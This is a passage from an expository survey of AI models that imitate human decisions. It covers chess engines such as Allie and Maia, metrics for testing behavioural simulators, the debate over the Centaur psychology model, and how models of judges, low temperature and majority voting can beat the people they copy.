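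*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) uses written requests to set the rating the engine plays at and the opening it uses. It adds a text-reading component to an existing chess network and trains only the added parts, leaving the original network unchanged.

### Allie's games against people

Predicting people's moves does not guarantee that a program will play at their level, so Zhang and colleagues put four versions of Allie on Lichess, along with Maia, and collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. They wanted a program that would win about half of its games against opponents of any strength.

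To measure this *skill calibration*, they divided the opponents into 200-point rating groups and estimated each program's playing strength from its results against each group. For example, a program that scores 75% against players with an average rating of 1500 is performing at about 1693, an error of 193 points. The table gives each program's average and largest error, and its estimated strength at the two ends of the range.

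| Program | Average error | Largest error | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled moves | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move, set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

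The sampled version set its rating to match its opponent's and chose moves at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities. It was well matched with weak players but scored only 11.1% against those rated above 2400. The fixed-search version explored 50 continuations before every move. The adaptive version averaged 50 but explored more when it predicted a person would think longer.

An average error of 49 points is small, since a player with a 49-point lead should score about 57%, while a 127-point lead gives 68%. The adaptive version did particularly well against players rated about 2500, where grandmaster strength is usually said to begin. But against the weakest opponents it was nearly 100 points too strong, and the sampled version was the better match.

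Chance accounts for some of the error. If the games were spread evenly over the five programs and eight rating groups, each estimate of strength would be based on fewer than 200 games, and even a perfectly calibrated program would show an average error of around 20 points. The improvement from 127 to 49 is much too large to be due to chance, but the advantage of adaptive over fixed search is less certain.

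The greedy version of Allie always played its most likely move. Zhang and colleagues also told it to play like someone rated 2500, whoever the opponent was, to see how strong Allie could be without search. Its crushing results against weak players may therefore come from the rating setting, the greedy choice of moves or both. The comparison with the sampled version is fairer against opponents rated about 2500, because the two versions then had nearly the same setting. Against those opponents, the greedy version performed 124 points better than the sampled version but still well below its opponents' level.

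In a survey after their games, 28.9% of respondents asked about Allie strongly agreed that it was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. All of them knew they were playing a program, which may have affected their answers. Many complained of late blunders, and some noticed that Allie paused over plainly forced moves. One player rated 2038 wrote that a piece Allie lost "seemed to come out of nowhere".

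### Why search hurt Maia and helped Allie

Strong players often consider a tempting move, work out the reply and reject it. A network without search can learn that such moves are tempting, but it has to recognize the danger from the position alone. Even rare oversights matter, because a program with a 1% chance of a losing mistake on each move will make at least one in about a third of 40-move games.

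*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) points out that the Maia network trained on players rated in the 1900s plays clearly below their level except in very fast games, when people have little time to calculate either. The weakest Maia networks, however, can outplay the people they copy. Search is the obvious way to make the stronger network play better, but in the original Maia study, exploring ten continuations before each move lowered accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

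The effect depends on how closely the search keeps to human moves. Allie's search and the searches that researchers added to Maia are both forms of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores one continuation at a time. At each position along the way, it follows the move *a* that has the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average estimated result of the continuations that began with move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that the human-trained network gives to that move. The search has tried the move *n*(*a*) times, and *N* is the total number of tries across all moves. The constant *c* sets how strongly *p*(*a*) influences the search. When the search finishes, the program chooses a move based on how often it tried each one.

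In the position where people choose A, B and C in the proportions 60/30/10, the second part of the formula is nearly the same for all three moves after 60, 30 and 10 tries, at between 0.09*c* and 0.10*c*. The search will therefore keep roughly to the human proportions if the moves look equally good, but it will try B more often if B starts to look better than A. The smaller *c* is, the smaller the difference in value needed to change the proportions much.

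Jacob and colleagues applied this search to three of the original Maia networks, with 50 continuations for each move. The table shows the percentage of moves each network matched among players of the rating it was trained on.

| Players' rating | No search | *c* = 10 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
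| 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

The same networks therefore predicted people better or worse depending on *c*. The search in the original Maia study probably gave too much weight to its own estimates and too little to human habit. The best setting raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100, but by 1.1 points for those rated 1900, who presumably calculate more.

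Allie's search also stays close to the moves its network predicts people will play, and it raised overall move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. The improvement appeared among players rated 2300 and above. Search can therefore make a program much stronger while hardly changing how often it matches people's moves, because avoiding a few blunders decides many games.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) adds evidence from the highest level of play. Matilda uses Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities. A small network learns from human games how much these evaluations should change those probabilities. Its training rewards it only for predicting the move the person played, so Matilda does not simply prefer the move Stockfish rates highest.

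Carlson measured average prediction error using the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human's move. Matilda reduced this error by about 4% for players rated 2800–2900, 12% for those rated 2900–3000 and 22% for those above 3000. To check that Stockfish's evaluations were responsible, Carlson trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with the evaluations and one without. Above 3000, the evaluations reduced the error by 9.6%. They helped most when Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided.

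Between 2500 and 2800, Matilda reduced the error by less than 1%, but Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations for only a small share of the positions in this range, so the result does not show that search is useless there. A test with the board game Go is more informative about skill. Adding search made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs' moves but reduced the error for professionals by about 2%. The reduction appeared in games from both 2014–15 and 2025, so memorization of moves from modern Go programs cannot fully explain it.

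In the same work, engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76% to 98% of the raw Lichess data for players rated above 3000. A model trained on this data without filtering out those accounts would mostly imitate computers. After Carlson removed these accounts, the test included only 105 players in that range.

### Copying one player

One player rated 1500 may attack at every opportunity while another exchanges pieces and waits. A model of all players at that rating can represent this lasting difference only as random variation. The same is true of a mistake that one player makes every time and others do not.

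Researchers first tried to copy individual players by training a Maia network further on one person's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this improved predictions only when the person had played about 5,000 games, and made them worse with 1,000. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take a typical person around 1,000 hours.

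Maia4All needs about 20 games by a player to model that player. It starts from Maia-2 and replaces the embeddings for rating categories with embeddings for individual players. In the first stage, the researchers train the whole network on players with many recorded games, called prototypes, taking equal numbers from each skill level. The network learns from these prototypes how players of similar strength can differ.

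In the second stage, another network finds the prototypes whose moves are most similar to a newcomer's. A weighted average of their embeddings becomes the newcomer's starting embedding, and further training adjusts only that embedding. Twenty games contain about 800 positions, which are too few to retrain the network's millions of parameters safely but enough to improve the embedding, a short list of numbers.

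Tang and colleagues tested Maia4All on 110 players who were not prototypes. With 20 games from each player, accuracy rose from about 51.4% to 53.2%, but only to 51.9% without the prototype stage. With 500 games, it reached 53.7%, so most of the benefit came from the first 20.

The improvement is less than two percentage points, but the differences it captures are distinctive. Given about 20 games by one of 1,100 prototype players, the matching network identified the right player 89% of the time. This is a privacy risk, because someone who plays under a new name may still be recognizable.

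Style seems to matter most among weaker players. When Carlson added personal embeddings to Matilda, prediction error fell by 1.4% for players rated 1000–1250 but by only 0.3% for those rated 2250–2500. Carlson suggests that more moves seem reasonable to weaker players, while stronger players more often agree on what to play.

### What chess has that most domains lack

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess for three reasons. Programs already play better than any person, so they are strong enough to match any human skill level. Online games provide an enormous number of human decisions, with the exact circumstances of each. The players range from beginners to world champions, and their ratings measure their strength accurately.

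Few other activities offer all three. A medical record may list a patient's symptoms and the doctor's decision but leave out what the doctor noticed and how rushed they were. Judges have no ratings that track how well they sentence. The Polish sentencing study had 232 decisions about one case, while Allie learned from 91 million games.

Chess also makes mistakes easier to identify, because most players want to win and an engine can estimate how much each move hurts their chances. When two doctors recommend different treatments, one may be wrong, or they may disagree about how much pain is worth another month of life. Developers could still train a model to copy the doctors' decisions, but they would have no equivalent of a chess engine to identify the errors.

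Even in chess, training data can be scarce. Zhang and colleagues found that halving Allie's training data lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, while doubling the network's size raised it by only 0.3 points. They had started with every blitz game played on Lichess in a year, so finding ten times as much data would be difficult. Slow games, in which people think longest, are much less common than fast ones.

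Some of the methods may still carry over where data are limited. *Amadeus* (2026) describes earlier work that learned personal styles in Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football. Tang and colleagues tried their two-stage method on writers, using 100 authors from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, as prototypes. With 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a new author, a language model trained this way had a perplexity of 16.5, compared with 16.8 for single-stage training.

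## Testing whether a model reproduces human behaviour

A program that behaves more like human players can get a lower score for matching their moves. In a position where 60% of players choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, a blunder, a program that always plays A never blunders and matches a randomly chosen player 60% of the time. A program that chooses at random in the players' own proportions blunders one time in ten, as they do, but matches a randomly chosen player only 46% of the time: 36% on A (0.6 × 0.6), 9% on B and 1% on C.

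Chess researchers usually score a model's top prediction instead of a sampled move. That removes the penalty, because the 60/30/10 model also ranks A first. But every other model that ranks A first also scores 60%.

| Probabilities for A/B/C | Matches, top prediction | Matches, sampled move | Average log probability | Blunders when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 60% | 46% | −0.90 | 10% |
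| 100/0/0 | 60% | 60% | −∞ | 0% |
| 98/1/1 | 60% | 59% | −1.85 | 1% |
| 40/35/25 | 60% | 37% | −1.00 | 25% |

Move-matching accuracy therefore tests whether a model can predict the move people make most often, but it doesn't measure whether the model would make the other moves as often as people do.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The average log probability does separate the four models, and faithful imitation scores best. Researchers often reverse the sign so that lower is better, and call the result *negative log-likelihood*.

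This score becomes infinitely bad if the model gives zero probability to even one answer that a person chose. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested several AI models on 24 established psychology tasks. On one task, a model called Laya received an infinitely bad score because its software rounded probabilities to four decimal places, which set the probabilities of 192 of the 108,248 human answers to zero. The *Brier score* avoids this problem. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and what happened, counting the chosen move as 1 and the others as 0. Lower scores are better, and in the chess position the faithful model averages 0.54 and the always-A model 0.80.

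A model can have a good average score and still be badly wrong about rare moves. A model that plays A 63% of the time, B 32% and C 5% has an average log probability of −0.92, only 0.02 short of the best possible, yet it plays C, the blunder, half as often as people do. A builder who cares about blunders should measure their frequency directly.

*Calibration* is another check. The builder collects all the moves to which the model gave a probability of about 10% and sees whether people played about a tenth of them. But a model can pass this test even if its predictions don't vary with the position. In the endgame study by Anderson and colleagues, the fitted blunder rate for amateurs was about 6% in easier positions and 38% in harder ones. If the two kinds of position were equally common, a model that predicted 22% for both would be perfectly calibrated. The builder should therefore compare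 predicted and actual error rates at each level of difficulty.

Hou found a failure of this kind in a task where people learn which response goes with each item and do worse when they have more items to keep in mind. A model called Nox answered correctly 86% of the time, but the extra items affected it much less than they affect people.

### Running the model alone

A model can pass all of these tests by predicting one choice at a time from a person's real history, but a simulator has to continue from its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and their payout rates swap after 50 rounds.

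Suppose a player stays with the first machine until round 54 and then switches to the second for good. A model that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. If the same model plays the game itself, it will pick one machine and keep choosing it, whatever the machines pay.

Overall frequencies can also mislead. A player who strictly alternates between left and right chooses left half the time, and so does one who tosses a coin. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports that language models could accurately reproduce a player's overall frequencies even when they had misjudged the player's strategy. The researchers also gave the models the true history at every step, to tell whether a model had applied a rule wrongly from the start or had accumulated errors as it continued from its own output.

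### The ceiling set by human inconsistency

In the 60/30/10 position, no model given only the position can exceed 60% accuracy or an average log probability of −0.90. Researchers call such a limit a *noise ceiling*.

Repeated questions provide a way to estimate it. Suppose that people answer the same two-option question twice and give the same answer a fraction *a* of the time. If the changes are random, the best a model can do is to predict each person's usual answer, and its accuracy will be at most

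$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

On many of the repeated gambles, people changed their answer at least 30% of the time. At a rate of 30%, *a* is 0.7 and the ceiling is about 82%. A score of 80% on such questions is therefore close to the best possible, and a score of 95% probably means the model was exposed to the answers.

The ceiling also depends on the information the model receives. If every chess player always played the same move in a given position, a model that was also given the player's identity could reach 100% accuracy. Few positions outside the opening come up twice for the same player, so it is hard to estimate how many of the 43% of moves that Maia-3 gets wrong were predictable.

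### Centaur

Psychologists have recently faced all of these questions over a model called Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it by further training Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, on Psych-101. This dataset contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, with each participant's whole session written out as text, including the instructions and every choice. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters and trained the model only to predict the choices.

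Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur's negative log-likelihood on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialized psychological models. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. But Namazova and colleagues point out that researchers normally fit such models to each participant separately, while this comparison used one set of parameters for everybody.

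Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did when the experimenters changed a task's cover story, when they added a third slot machine to a two-machine game, and when the task was logical reasoning, which Psych-101 doesn't include. In a set of economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people.

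Binz and colleagues then let Centaur play on its own. In the *horizon task*, a player sees four results from two slot machines and then has either one free choice or six. With six, it makes sense to try the less familiar machine first, because the player can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8, with a similar tendency to explore. In another game, some people learn only from which actions paid off, some plan ahead, and others combine the two. Centaur's runs showed the same mixture.

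### Centaur's unhuman sequences

Namazova and colleagues found much less human-like behaviour. In the game where the slot machines swap, Centaur predicted the player's next choice better than Llama did but adapted less when it played alone. In some runs it chose the first machine every time, even after the swap, and in others it chose each machine about half the time. The player whose choices it predicted was a simple learning program, so the experiment shows that a model can predict choices well but play poorly. It does not compare Centaur with people directly.

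In the horizon test, which did use human data, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialized model. When it played alone, it did not reproduce the difference in people's behaviour between having one choice left and having six, and its share of good choices did not rise over the six rounds as people's did. Namazova and colleagues may disagree with Binz and colleagues partly because Binz and colleagues compared total points and a general tendency to explore, while Namazova and colleagues compared choices round by round. A model can earn as many points as people do without making its choices in the same order. Hou's later test supports the critics, because eight models, including a smaller version of Centaur called Minitaur, all responded less than people do to having more choices ahead.

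The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player works out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur, which had not trained on this test, was much more likely than people to stick with an old rule and to abandon a correct one.

Hou used the same card test to compare how accurately models sort cards with how well they predict human choices. Nox sorted most accurately of the seven openly available models, but it predicted human choices worse than a model that gave every option the same probability. Minitaur predicted human choices best, and when Hou made every model take its most likely action, it also sorted most accurately. A tester should therefore use a model's probabilities to choose actions the same way the finished system will.

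Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Their team includes researchers from both sides. They used Centaur in place of participants in an automated search for theories of how people choose between two products. Over 25 cycles, language models designed experiments, Centaur supplied the answers, and a language model rewrote whichever of two competing theories fitted worse. The researchers then tested the final two theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the textbook theories that began the search. Theories from a similar search with human participants had an error of 0.018, but that search had used these same ten experiments.

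Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur departs from human behaviour in places. They argue that a simulator used to search for theories can be less accurate than one used to make exact estimates, because it only has to be right about whatever distinguishes the competing theories. Their result comes from a single run on a task with no feedback, in which each choice was independent of the last, so Centaur's weakness with sequences could not affect it.

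### Shortcuts and small models

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on statistical patterns in the answers instead of understanding the tasks. On four tasks, they removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always press J, or deleted everything except the participant's past choices. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the past choices.

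Centaur nearly always did significantly better with the original text, so it does use some of that text. The misleading instruction is also hard to interpret, because the transcript still showed a person who was not always pressing J, and a good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction. Binz and colleagues had not replied to Live Science's questions when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In that article, Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the broader programme, since they tested only four tasks.

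Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. For an experiment with *k* possible answers, they measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived a change to the text:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *L* is the negative log-likelihood, so *R* is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. Removing the instructions left an average *R* of 0.84. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and earned with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", *R* fell to −0.12. These models evidently needed the content of the experiments as well as past choices. Centaur probably does too, since its training was similar.

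Oh and Gobet also tested how large such a model has to be by training fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. For new participants in familiar experiments, 600 million parameters were enough to match a reconstruction of Centaur more than a hundred times larger, if training could adjust enough of the added parameters. The eight main models scored within 0.028 of one another. This may mean they were close to the noise ceiling, but models that share a training method could also share a blind spot.

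In eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models' scores spanned a range of 0.244, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices. A model's success with new participants is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on new tasks.

Oh and Gobet started from language models without the further training that turns them into assistants. They cite *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which found that this training makes models resemble people less, across model families and sizes. That finding is broader than the result of Shapira and colleagues, who found the same effect in repeated games but the reverse in simple lotteries.

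### Does predicting behaviour explain it?

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that successful prediction is not explanation and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. In their tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven (Kritik Bakis, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, 2025, a repost of a Science news story). This is a failure for a model meant to reproduce human error, whether or not prediction counts as explanation.

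A theory of memory should also rule out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a model built like Centaur could fit such results too, because it proposes no mechanism. They call it a model of behaviour without cognition. They also note that Centaur reads text while many participants saw pictures or worked under time pressure, and that Binz and colleagues had not tested the text versions on people.

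Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested other language models on one of Centaur's main tasks. With no special training on the task and only access to information about its structure, these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against concluding from similar behaviour that a model works the way a person does.

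Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a theory, which they leave to future research, but they give an example of how a predictor can help to find one. For an experiment on choosing between two products, a language model generated the rule that people pick the product with more good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule fitted worse than Centaur, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted well, in which people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both considerations fitted as well as Centaur, and a person can read and understand it.

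A builder needs to know why a model makes its mistakes only when relying on its predictions under conditions that no one has tested.

### What a simulated novice knows

*Playing Dumb* investigates why Maia-2, the chess network that takes players' ratings as an input, makes such mistakes. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but plays the best move from some higher setting upward. At the lowest setting, the network might blunder because it lacks information about the position, or because it has the information but doesn't use it.

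The researchers wrote exact definitions of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from the network's internal activity whether a concept is present on the board. In 93.6% of the positions, the low-setting move failed to deal with at least one concept that the high-setting move handled. Yet the probes' average accuracy was close to 96% at every setting, and probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others. When Maia-2 leaves a knight to be captured, its internal activity usually still contains the information that the knight is under attack.

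The researchers next retrained only the output layer, which turns this activity into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts to choose the best move at every setting. On new positions, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% for ratings below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% for ratings from 1800 to 1999.

The researchers ran two checks because retraining could have taught the output layer to play better chess. A layer trained for one concept did not generally improve play in positions that involved other concepts, and above the lowest band it made play worse. A layer trained only on activity from the highest setting still found 80.0% of the best moves in the lowest band. In another experiment, the researchers left the network's weights unchanged and amplified the internal features most closely associated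 with each concept. This raised the share of best moves found in the lowest band to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

The researchers chose positions where Maia-2 fails at the low setting and succeeds at the high one, so these percentages do not describe ordinary games. They also tested concepts that a program can check on the current board, and the results may differ for long plans. Some of the result is unsurprising because Maia-2 extracts features of the board before the rating has any influence.

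Even so, the findings are a warning to anyone who uses a simulated novice to learn what students don't know. When Maia-2 loses a knight while simulating a novice, it usually does have information about the threat. A teacher who assumed it didn't might plan a lesson on spotting threats. Even if the model's moves matched a novice's perfectly, they could be a poor guide to which lesson would help. A builder who wants to simulate a student's knowledge has to test that separately, for example by asking real students which pieces are in danger and comparing their answers with what probes find in the model.

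The study had no human participants, so it does not show that human novices see the threats they fail to answer. Maia-2 uses the same weights to predict weak and strong players, so it needs information that a beginner may never have learned to notice. Some beginners probably do see a threat and fail to respond, but only experiments with beginners can show how many. The researchers also do not claim that a language model told to act like a novice works in the same way. They do suggest that evaluators test an AI system under several conditions, because a weak performance in one role may understate what it can do.

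### Choosing the tests

The most useful tests depend on what the model is for.

- For an opponent, the builder should play complete games against people at every level and check that the results are even, as Zhang and colleagues did with Allie. Error rates in easy and hard positions come next, because players notice a program that calculates perfectly and then gives away a piece. An extra percentage point of move-matching accuracy matters much less.
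- For a simulator, the builder should run the model many times without any human history and compare both the typical run and the spread between runs with real ones. If the simulator will be used to compare prices or lesson plans, its behaviour has to change with them as people's does. The test data should include whole experiments that the model has never seen, as well as new participants.
- For a preference model, the builder should score each person's next choice by its likelihood and compare the result with a ceiling estimated from repeated questions. Running the model alone matters less, because the person's real history is available. The probabilities of mistakes need special care. A model that gives the blunder C a 1% chance instead of 10% makes each C ten times as strong as evidence that the player was not trying to win. Even a perfect score leaves open whether a choice that someone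 makes every time is a preference or a habitual mistake.

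## Turning an imitator into a better decision-maker

A faithful model of a doctor will misdiagnose patients as often as the doctor does. That suits a simulation of a hospital but not a system that advises patients. Several methods start from human decisions and produce better ones, and they differ in which mistakes they remove.

### Models of judges

The oldest of these methods comes from psychology. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings of 861 psychiatric patients by 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had read each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and placed the patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses.

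Goldberg then used the diagnoses to compare the psychologists with their models. In 86% of cases the model was more accurate than the psychologist it copied. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' ratings 0.31. Even when Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

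The models do better because a weighted sum is perfectly consistent, with no occasion noise. But it also loses any sound judgment that it cannot express, such as noticing that two scores are worrying only in combination. Goldberg's formula for the model's advantage shows both effects:

$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here *R*<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum that best predicts them (0.46), and *R*<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the weighted sum that models that psychologist (0.77 on average). *G* is the correlation between the two sums (0.68), and *C* is the correlation between their prediction errors (0.08). With these averages, the model gains about 0.07 by being consistent and loses about 0.045 by ignoring combinations, so it ends up just under 0.03 ahead of the psychologist.

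Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of that average had a correlation of only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the scatter, so modeling could add little.

The best weighted sum reached 0.46. The typical model reached only 0.31 because it copied the wrong weights that the psychologists had given the scores. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that misconceptions the judges share will survive in a model of their judgments.

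In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes questioned how much of the judges' expertise these models capture. He and a colleague, Corrigan, had built rival models with weights of random size, making sure only that each piece of information counted in the right direction, so that better test scores, for example, always raised the prediction. They also tried giving every piece of information the same weight. The table gives average correlations with the true outcomes.

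| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

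The models of judges beat the judges every time, but models with random weights did about as well overall, and models with equal weights did better. So the judges' weights added little. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model could predict survival from the features the doctors had recorded.

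Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the models were less accurate than the people they imitated. Loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, while models of them were right 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models were then more accurate than the loan officers they imitated. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a later meta-analysis, also found that models of judges are more accurate than the judges, especially where the outcome is objective.

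### Lowering the temperature

A weighted sum replaces a judge's varying ratings with a typical one. Where people choose between separate actions, a builder can do something similar by lowering the temperature, which makes the common choices more common. If people choose action *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the probability at temperature *T* is

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the 60/30/10 chess model squares its probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78% for A, 20% for B and 2% for C, so the model blunders about a fifth as often as the players do. At 0.25 it plays A 94% of the time and almost never plays C.

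The formula uses only each move's popularity, so it reduces cautious choices of B as well as the blunders. If A had been a trap, the model would now choose it 78% of the time.

### Why copying alone cannot beat the best contributor

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model trained only to imitate people can outperform all of them. (This is Edwin Zhang. Yiming Zhang led the work on Allie.) They assume that the model copies its data perfectly and that each of the *k* contributors is equally likely to have supplied the action in any situation. The model's probabilities are then the average of the contributors' probabilities. Its expected reward *R* is therefore the average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it:

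$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{contributor } i) \le \max_i R(\text{contributor } i)$$

Suppose three players face the same three positions and each blunders in a different one, so each gets two out of three right. A perfect imitator plays the right move two-thirds of the time in each position, so it also averages two out of three. At a temperature near zero, however, it always plays the move most players chose and gets all three right.

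Sampling at low temperature works as a majority vote among the contributors. Edwin Zhang and colleagues prove that it beats the best contributor if and only if always taking the most popular action would. It can also improve on a single person who makes random mistakes, because the right action is still the one that person takes most often.

The researchers tested this with chess networks trained on the moves of Lichess games, written as text, without the board or the rules. They trained one network on games by players rated up to 1000, one on players up to 1300, and one on players up to 1500, then estimated each network's strength from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. With the temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the weaker one. The 1500 network was no stronger than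 the best players in its training data.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. By Stockfish's evaluation, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 network's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this pattern if the network were avoiding occasional blunders. Some of those blunders may have been the network's own rather than copied from the players it was trained on, since imperfect imitation also introduces new mistakes.

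The researchers suggest that the 1500 network failed to improve because its data were less varied. In common positions, the players in that dataset chose among fewer moves. Random mistakes may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. This account is plausible, but the chess evidence comes from only three networks, and the players they learned from differed in skill as well as in the variety of their moves.

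Maia's bots show a similar pattern. At low temperatures, the weakest ones outplay the people they copy. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the vote removing individual players' mistakes. But the bots' strength rose much less from one training band to the next than the players' did, so the strongest bot was hundreds of rating points too weak in all but the fastest games. Voting among strong players' moves can't replace the calculation that produced them. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) also note in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that cloned policies often perform clearly worse than the average person in their training data.

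### When the majority is wrong

Suppose that five people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time, but this falls to 32% if each voter is right only 40% of the time. Adding voters strengthens both effects, and with 101 voters the figures are about 98% and 2%.

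Voting therefore makes a common error, such as the usual answer to the Linda problem, more common. Voting also helps less when the voters aren't independent. If the five voters all learned the answer from the same book, they will be right or wrong together, and the vote will be no more accurate than one of them.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if much less than half of people give it, as long as the mistakes are scattered. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using a small language model and a large set of invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. The model answered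 more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 it was right about as often as a single expert.

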